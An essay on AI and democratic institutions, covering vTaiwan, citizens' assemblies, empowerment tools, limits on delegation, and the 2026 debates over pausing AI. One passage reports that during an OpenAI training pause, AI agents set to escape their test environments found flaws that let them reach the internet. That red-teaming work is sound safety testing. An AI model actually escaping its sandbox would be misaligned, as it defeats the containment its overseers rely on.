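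HennyGe Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* (2026), objects to the goal itself. She follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that values such as liberty and equality sometimes conflict and that these conflicts have no right answer. Democracy manages them by letting the losers try again. If three council members lose the vote on the library, they keep their seats and can raise it next year. If software merges their view into a statement that all nine can accept, people may forget that anyone disagreed. Councils do need compromises, though, and a system could report the remaining disagreements next to the statement. Her objection is strongest against software that measures success only by agreement.

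Wichers also gives a reason to doubt that AI can be a neutral adviser. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests that a language model offers something like a "point-of-view from nowhere", because it has no personal agenda. But Wichers cites a working paper by Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall, who asked five leading chatbots for voting advice before Japan's 2026 election. The chatbots consistently recommended the Japanese Communist Party to simulated left-leaning voters, although more moderate parties held similar positions on the issues tested. The chatbots could freely read the party's website and newspaper, while most major Japanese news outlets block AI companies' software. A model with no agenda can therefore still favour whoever publishes the most accessible text.

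### Ability, will or power?

Whether better tools are the wrong kind of answer depends on what people lack. They may lack the ability to work out what they want or how to get it, the will to spend time on it, or the power to make someone act. Suppose every resident had a perfect adviser on the library. The adviser could change the outcome if residents didn't know that closing the library would save only $3 each. It would change little if they knew but didn't care enough to attend a meeting, and nothing if the council had already sold the building.

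People can also lack the will to take part because they lack power. It is sensible to skip a meeting that can't affect anything. Decide Madrid, the Spanish capital's online platform, attracted almost half a million sign-ups, and residents submitted 28,000 proposals after 2015. Only one became policy, according to Beth Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, and sign-ups later fell sharply. Many of the proposals may have deserved to fail, but residents who saw those results had little reason to submit more, and a more convenient app wouldn't have changed that.

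### What happened to vTaiwan

vTaiwan is the strongest example of software helping a divided public to agree. It began after the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when students occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade agreement with China. That December, a government minister, Jaclyn Tsai, asked a group of civic-minded programmers called g0v to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy.

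Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) describes a process with four stages:

1. Someone proposes an issue, which goes ahead only if both the responsible government body and vTaiwan's volunteers accept it.
2. For about a month, people write short statements online and vote on one another's.
3. Officials, experts and interested groups discuss the results at a meeting that anyone can watch online.
4. Organizers turn the points of agreement into a proposal, which the government must accept or explain why it won't.

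The second stage uses Polis, open-source software that groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that several groups support. Users can't reply to one another, which limits trolling. According to Hung (2020), a statement counted as agreed only if the majority group and at least half of the minority supported it. If the two groups make up 60% and 40% of participants, that means at least 80% support overall.

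The method worked in the dispute over Uber, which taxi drivers opposed when it entered Taiwan. Opinions were hostile at first, but participants came to agree on statements such as "the government should set up a fair regulatory regime", Democracy Technologies reports. That statement is vague enough for almost anyone to accept, but other points were more specific, and Hung reports that the government adopted most of them. For example, taxis that used an app no longer had to be yellow, but they could pick up only passengers who had booked through it. Uber disagreed with the resulting rules and left Taiwan, then returned on a smaller scale, according to Equal Times.

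Claims about vTaiwan's wider success vary. Democracy Technologies cites vTaiwan's own count that about 21 of 26 issues (80%) had led to decisive government action by 2018. Participedia makes the stronger claim that the government carried out over 80% of vTaiwan's proposals. Noveck writes that over 200,000 people took part, but according to Participedia that was the size of the mailing list, and individual discussions on Polis drew 350 to 2,300 people. These participants chose to join, and were probably richer and better educated than the average resident.

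The government then stopped relying on vTaiwan. Noveck quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create it, as saying that it had not been used "for any major decisions since 2018". Hsu added that legislators didn't take it seriously because the government had no duty to adopt its recommendations. The government did have to explain any refusal, but that evidently wasn't enough to make legislators take vTaiwan seriously.

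Officials could also keep an issue away from vTaiwan, and they mostly used it for the digital economy. In 2020 the government planned a new electronic identity card that would affect nearly everyone. Hung called for a vTaiwan consultation because the public had been given no formal say. In January 2021, political pressure from human-rights groups and security experts led the government to suspend the card, without vTaiwan playing a part.

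Taiwan's government kept the forms of public participation that it could run itself, while vTaiwan, the independent process, lost its role. In an interview published by archive.tw (2020), digital minister Audrey Tang said that a similar process run mainly by civil servants had already handled 60 cases. A separate government site, Join, covers subjects such as drunk driving and child abuse, and reaches more older people than vTaiwan did. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung, the agency concerned must give a reasoned answer to any Join petition with 5,000 supporters, but petitioners and officials have little in-depth discussion.

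vTaiwan now has five to seven active volunteers, no direct government support and about 50 participants per event, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*. The volunteers use AI to summarize opinions, and participants vote on whether the summaries are accurate. They have reason to check. When volunteers used AI to make comments on a fraud law more polite, it replaced a word that can mean an ordinary driver with "basic labor of the fraud gangsters". Their influence is indirect, but they put a proposal about the law on Join and won enough support to get a meeting.

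Polis is no worse at finding agreement than it was in 2015, so its ability can't explain vTaiwan's decline. In 2015 the government needed to regain the public's trust after a mass protest, and a minister had asked for the platform. The protest gave people power that they could use through vTaiwan. This interpretation can't be tested, since nobody can rerun the Uber case without the protest, but it fits both vTaiwan's early success and its later decline.

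### Would citizens' assemblies do better?

In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Antoine Vergne likes Drago and Laine's programme but thinks it relies too much on elections and existing representative bodies, which he considers too slow for AI. He would put permanent citizens' assemblies first. Separate groups of randomly selected people would examine safety, the economy and legal rights, and another group would settle conflicts between them. AI would translate expert evidence and find counterarguments, but the citizens would make the decisions.

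Random selection solves one of vTaiwan's problems by reaching people who would never sign up, but it doesn't oblige anyone to follow the result. Vergne's main example is the French climate convention of 2019–20, whose 150 members produced 149 proposals in seven weekends. He writes that more than 60% of the proposals are now policy. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened others. In early 2021 the members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. The two assessments can be consistent, because a weakened proposal can still count as policy.

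Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect. Its 99 members recommended liberalizing the law. Parliament agreed and put the question to a referendum, which Ireland requires for any constitutional change, and about 66% voted in favor. Team Mirai, a new Japanese party, found another route to power. Its chatbot collected over 6,000 suggestions before the 2026 election, and the party chose to represent voters who doubted the tax cuts that other parties were promising.

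| Case | What people produced | Who had to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan on Uber | Agreement on new rules | A government that had asked for it | Most points adopted |
| Decide Madrid | 28,000 proposals | The city government | One became policy |
| French climate convention | 149 proposals | A president who had promised to pass them on | Many adopted in part, some rejected |
| Irish assembly | A recommendation on abortion | Parliament, then voters | Constitution changed |
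| Team Mirai | Over 6,000 suggestions | A party that needed votes | 11 seats in parliament |

The route to a decision seems to matter more than how sophisticated the tool is. The Irish assembly used no AI and had far fewer participants than Decide Madrid. But these are famous cases, not a representative sample, and they differ in many other ways. Team Mirai, too, might have won its seats without a chatbot.

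It isn't obvious that such processes should bind governments. Wichers praises vTaiwan and citizens' assemblies because they leave the final judgment to political actors, but Hsu blames the same feature for vTaiwan's decline. If 2,300 self-selected people could make law for a country of more than 23 million, everyone else would have good reason to object. The Irish arrangement avoided this problem because the assembly only made recommendations and the whole electorate decided.

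Oleart and Palomo Hernández would reject Vergne's proposal too. They think assemblies turn citizens into isolated individuals and draw attention away from parties, unions and social movements, which can keep up the pressure after a meeting ends. Taiwan's experience supports their emphasis on movements. Ireland's experience counts against dismissing assemblies in general, although campaigners there had also worked for decades to change the law.

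### Can institutions survive without better technology?

Drago and Laine reply to the critics that, because of the intelligence curse, "institutional solutions alone won't be stable". For example, a council funded by one data centre's taxes could repeal residents' right to a binding vote on the budget at little risk to itself. Drago and Laine therefore want technology that keeps people economically useful.

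This argument supports only some tools. An assistant that makes a worker more productive could preserve her bargaining power, but a deliberation platform doesn't make anyone depend on her. Drago and Laine also call for campaign finance reform and faster courts, so their programme is not pure solutionism. Norway's institutions stayed stable after the oil money arrived, but the country still needed human teachers, police officers and soldiers, so its example doesn't fully show what would happen if AI replaced them.

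Vitalik Buterin makes a different case in "My techno-optimism", arguing that technology and geography affect which kinds of government can survive. Switzerland could leave a lot of power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. He hopes defensive technology can do the same elsewhere. If filters keep the air in a council chamber clean, for instance, members can go on meeting during an epidemic, and the mayor has a weaker case for ruling by decree.

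The best answer to the solutionism critique is arms control, where a political solution depended on a technical one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, even though the Soviet Union wouldn't accept foreign inspectors, because each side could count the other's launchers from space. Without satellites, a treaty would have been much harder to trust. But the two governments already wanted an agreement and had the power to sign one, so the example sets a demanding standard for empowerment tools.

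*The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) expresses hope that AI can go further and change the basic economics of collective action. It acknowledges the risk of diagnosing solutionism while proposing technical means itself. Easier participation helps people who lack time, but participation also becomes easier for their opponents.

### Print and the personal computer

Some historical evidence suggests that a technology can redistribute power. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that print let scholars compare reliable copies of the same text and helped the Reformation spread beyond the Church's control. The economist Jared Rubin later found that European cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant.

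Historians dispute how much of this the press itself caused. Adrian Johns argues in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were often pirated and full of errors, and that readers came to trust them only after printers, booksellers and scholars had built institutions to make them reliable. Korea had movable metal type before Gutenberg, but the royal court controlled much of the printing and no comparable upheaval followed. The Church also used the press, and indulgences are among Gutenberg's earliest surviving work. The press weakened some authorities where printers could sell to a large public and where rival rulers protected dissenters.

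The personal computer is a weaker example. Drago and Laine write that without it, computers would have remained a tool for centralizing power, but they cite no historian. In *A People's History of Computing in the United States* (2018), Joy Lisi Rankin shows that students in New Hampshire and Minnesota wrote programs and exchanged messages in the 1960s and 1970s on terminals connected to large shared computers. Schools, universities and public money gave them access before most people could buy a machine. Owning a computer gave people more independence than using a shared one, but they have since lost much of that independence to the companies that store their data.

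### When influence becomes too easy

Even a tool that did give people power could backfire. Kulveit and colleagues warn that giving individuals more power over the state would make the state more vulnerable to harmful changes in culture. They are not sure that direct democracy would serve people better in the long run.

Suppose residents could change the city budget every evening on their phones. If AI-written stories convinced 55% of them on Monday that the library was dangerous, it could close on Tuesday, before anyone had checked the claim. With an annual budget and a public debate, the council has months to discover the mistake. Critics' proposals to give citizens binding power carry the same risk, because a referendum can also follow a false story. Delay helps only if people use the time to find out what is true, which a good fact-checker could make easier.

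### Which claims survive?

The critics are right that a tool can't oblige officials to listen. Nothing in vTaiwan's record suggests that better software would have restored its influence after 2018. The critics have less evidence that working on tools draws effort away from politics. The programmers who protested in Taiwan also built vTaiwan, which gave them more access to ministers than they had before. It is unknown whether they would have achieved more by founding a party or a union.

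The tool-builders are right that officials as well as citizens may be held back by a lack of ability. Weinberg (2026) argues that AI makes structured discussion possible among tens of thousands of people, but that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern it. A tool can help a council that wants to listen to 20,000 residents but can't read everything they write, though the tool-builders can't assume that the council wants to listen.

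Before buying a tool, a city could commit to responding to its results. For example, the council could pass a rule that its members must vote publicly, within 60 days, on any proposal with enough support across opposing groups. Members could still reject the proposal, but their names would be on record before the next election. That rule would give residents some influence even through a simple website, whereas without it the council could ignore the results of the most advanced deliberation system available.

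## Is it easier to speed up the tools or to slow the delegation?

It is easier to speed up one empowerment tool than to slow AI development, because a single team can build a tool without anyone's permission. AI companies paused training several times in 2026, but each pause was short, and the US government opposes a general slowdown. Limits on the use of AI are more practical. A city can decide on its own that only its council may pass a budget, and California has banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. However, people can profit from getting around such limits.

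### Four ways to bring a tool forward

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to make an AI tool arrive sooner. The city's advisory system could use all of them:

1. Improve the data and the tests. Developers collect old budgets from many cities, along with what each library closure or bus cut really saved, and train the system on them. They hold back some cases and score how well the system predicts the savings.
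2. Build better scaffolding and train the model further. Scaffolding is the software around a model. It could have the model draft fifty budgets, check the arithmetic in each and show members the ones that differ most. Further training could reward the model for listing what it left out.
3. Get the tool more computing power. A government or an AI company could pay for the system to compare thousands of budgets instead of fifty. As AI takes over more research, whoever controls the computers will also decide which tools get better fastest.
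4. Remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI. The city can put its accounts in a standard format, approve the purchase and train its staff before the system is finished.

The best way to speed up a tool depends on what is delaying it. Suppose collecting the data takes eight months, building the software takes four, and getting the city's approval takes nine. These steps take 21 months if done one after another. If the city starts its approval process on the first day, it can use the tool after 12 months, which saves nine. Having enough computing power to finish the software overnight would save only four.

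A better model may make scaffolding useless, but developers can still use a good test on later models.

### When a few months change the order

A small speed-up matters most if it brings the remedy ahead of the danger. Suppose an agent that can set a whole city budget goes on sale in month 24, and the advisory system would be ready in month 26. If developers finish the system three months sooner, the council can try it before the agent goes on sale. If the system was due in month 36, the same speed-up would still leave it nine months behind the agent.

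Nobody knows these dates in advance. If the tool is equally likely to be ready at any time from a year before the agent to a year after it, speeding up the tool by three months has a one in eight chance of reversing the order. If the range is three years either way, the chance is one in 24. Delaying the agent by three months has the same chance, so the choice between them depends on which is easier to do.

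The argument fits a virus and its vaccine better than it fits delegation, because people hand over decisions one at a time and there is no single starting date. For the council, the date that matters most may be the day it signs a long contract for the agent or closes its budget office. A tool that arrives later can still help with the decisions the members have kept.

### Who can act alone?

Forethought prefers speeding up helpful tools to slowing dangerous ones, partly because fewer people object to it. It also points out that a new technology needs only one successful developer, while a delay can fail if one developer continues development. If five companies agree to a delay and each has an independent 80% chance of keeping to it, all five will do so only about a third of the time. If five teams try to build a tool and each has a 20% chance of success, also independent, at least one will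 succeed about two-thirds of the time.

But a tool also needs users, which one team can't supply. A negotiation tool achieves nothing until the other side agrees to use it. Some delays, however, don't need consensus. A council can refuse to buy a budget agent even if every other city has one. Forethought's argument is therefore strong against trying to stop anyone from inventing a technology, but much weaker against limiting its use in one institution.

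Speeding up tools could also speed up AI in general, although Forethought expects that effect to be very small for tools such as automated negotiation. Suppose a project brings a tool forward by 26 weeks and capable agents forward by one week. The tool gains 25 weeks on the agents, but every other project that prepares people for those agents loses a week. If thirty equally valuable projects each lose a week, the total loss is greater than the gain. This risk is a good reason to build tools on existing models and avoid projects that mainly improve AI research. But a typical fact-checker or budget adviser will bring agents forward by far less than a week, so the risk doesn't justify building no tools at all.

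### Limits on delegation

Kulveit and colleagues list several ways to limit AI's influence directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions or restrict how much AI systems do on their own in particular fields. In the city, for example, software might move up to $1,000 between accounts, while the treasurer approves anything larger. Governments could also tax revenue that AI generates and use the money to support people and subsidize human participation in important work.

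A tax can change which product a firm buys. In the earlier example, an agent was worth $38,000 a year to a firm and an assistant $16,000, so a tax of just over $22,000 on the agent would make the assistant the better buy. If the agent improved from doing 60% of the work to 80%, the tax would have to exceed $38,000. The government would have to keep raising the tax as AI got better, and firms would dispute how much of their revenue came from AI.

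Kulveit and colleagues mainly object to such limits because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. Suppose a law requires a person to do work that an agent would do for $38,000 less, and inspectors catch one violation in twenty. A fine would have to exceed $760,000 to make breaking the law unprofitable. A firm may also follow the wording of a law in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an employer might try to get around a ban like California's by having a manager approve each dismissal in a few seconds.

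Laws are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including software for hiring and firing. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. If the length of task that agents can handle keeps doubling every four months, it will grow sixteenfold during that delay.

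### Slowing training and slowing use

Most of the debate in 2026 was about slowing the training of new models rather than the use of existing ones. If every company stopped training tomorrow, a city could still let a model released last year manage its budget, and large companies that don't yet use agents widely could keep introducing them. A limit on use would cover any model a city buys, but it wouldn't stop the next one from being more capable and more tempting to use.

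| 2026 | What happened | What it slowed |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees of AI companies asked for ways to pace AI development | Nothing directly |
| August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training | Training |
| September | OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days | Training and OpenAI's own use |
| November | Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks | Training |
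| During the year | California banned AI-only firing decisions | Use |
| During the year | The EU postponed its high-risk duties | Nothing; it delayed a limit on use |

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatures in one early count. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. It did not ask for a pause, and its signatories disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said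 developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden around these new capability levels".

OpenAI's pauses were mainly for repairs. In August it stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release while it secured its research systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. During the September pause, it had AI agents try to break out of their test environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October. These repairs were useful, but they didn't reduce the amount of work customers handed to AI. *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, mentions that OpenAI had released new versions of its Astra and Sol models by late November.

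### Why governments haven't slowed AI

In September, Amodei called for slower AI development in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking a global agreement. He thought gaining "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman agreed.

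President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after the essay appeared, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and that Congress is divided. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, treated Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

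Trump repeated his position at a November summit of Pacific countries in China, saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Days earlier, his government had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. The United States is therefore willing to slow China's AI development but not its own, which makes a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. California's ban on firings decided by AI alone didn't need support from Trump or China, though Congress could still override state laws.

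On 30 November Amodei published a second essay proposing a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new model and let outsiders test it, and the government could block dangerous ones. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

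Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the same day with a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures. The proposal also leaves open who would verify the limits and what would happen to a company that broke them.

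Other critics want much more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. But it doesn't think every step has to wait for China. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it may be good to start with domestic rules and extend them abroad later.

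### How much time does a delay buy?

A delay in one part of AI development can set back overall progress by much less than the length of the delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of Anthropic's measures and Amodei's proposal.

| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
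|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

In the model, Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay happens once, and researchers keep improving their methods during it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller experiments are continuing, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. The waiting periods have a larger effect because the model applies them repeatedly as AI improves.

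These figures are medians from wide ranges, and they depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own development. They also come from a group that wants a longer slowdown. Still, they suggest that speeding up a neglected tool by several months could gain it more time than any company's pause in 2026 did.

A general delay, though, would help every tool, court and council that has to prepare for AI doing office work. A required wait of 60 to 90 days would give each of them about four extra months. Funders would have to speed up each tool separately to gain as much time, and they can't speed up a court in the same way. If governments could agree on a legally required wait and enforce it, it would be worth far more than one faster tool.

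### Comparing the approaches

| | Speeding up a tool | Limiting use | Slowing training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months, if existing models are good enough | Weeks for a council rule, years for some laws | Immediate at one company, slow across countries |
| Who can act | One team, but it needs users | A company, city or state, for its own decisions | One company briefly; a long slowdown needs rivals too |
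| Evasion | People can ignore the tool or use it to delegate | People approve decisions unread | Developers hide research or move it abroad |
| Loss if it fails | Money and staff time | Honest firms pay while others cheat | Cautious companies fall behind |

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could write risk-report rules for Amodei's proposed law that a determined company couldn't game. Caution also puts companies that take it seriously at a disadvantage. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

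A limit on delegating to AI can also do harm when it works as intended. If an AI system would find tax errors that cost poor residents money, banning it leaves those residents worse off every year. A tool meant to empower people usually does less harm when it fails, because people can stop using it. The main exception is a tool that gives people false confidence. A council that trusts a bad forecast may make a worse decision than it would have made without one.

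### How each could help the other

Better tools can make limits on delegation cheaper to obey, which partly answers Kulveit and colleagues' objection. Suppose a proper review of a proposed dismissal takes a manager two hours and costs $80, at $40 an hour. A tool that gathers the evidence, including any that supports the worker, might cut the review to half an hour and $20, so the employer would have less to gain from skipping it. The law also gives employers a reason to buy the tool, which solves part of the funding problem.

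Tools can also reveal whether people are really deciding. An inspector could slip invented cases with obvious mistakes into the manager's queue. A manager who reads carefully and catches 80% of such mistakes would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 times, so one who approves all five is almost certainly not reading them. The test wouldn't detect a manager who reads every file but always defers to the software on close calls.

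Tools that verify treaties could help with the largest obstacle to slowing training, which is that competitors can't tell whether the others are slowing down too. OpenAI doesn't know what its rivals are doing, and the United States and China have even less reason to trust each other. A system that checked how companies used their computers without revealing their secrets could make an agreement possible, although it would not make either government want one.

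Slowing AI gives people more time to build, test and adopt the tools. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the time available for making AI safe matters even if AI does most of the work. Similarly, even if AI could write the software for an advisory system in a day, the council would still need at least one full budget year to learn whether to trust the system's forecasts.

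OpenAI's proposal connects the two approaches more directly, because Altman would raise the limit on AI as human capabilities grow. That could give AI companies a reason to build tools that make people more capable. It would also give them a reason to exaggerate people's gains, for instance by counting everything people can do with an assistant as their own ability. To avoid this, a test would have to measure what council members understand about a budget after the software is switched off.

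Limits on delegation can also block the tools if lawmakers write them too broadly. A rule that keeps AI out of budget decisions would ban the advisory system along with the agent. A rule that only the council may pass a budget, and only after having at least two weeks to examine it, would let members use the advisory system but stop the agent from replacing them.
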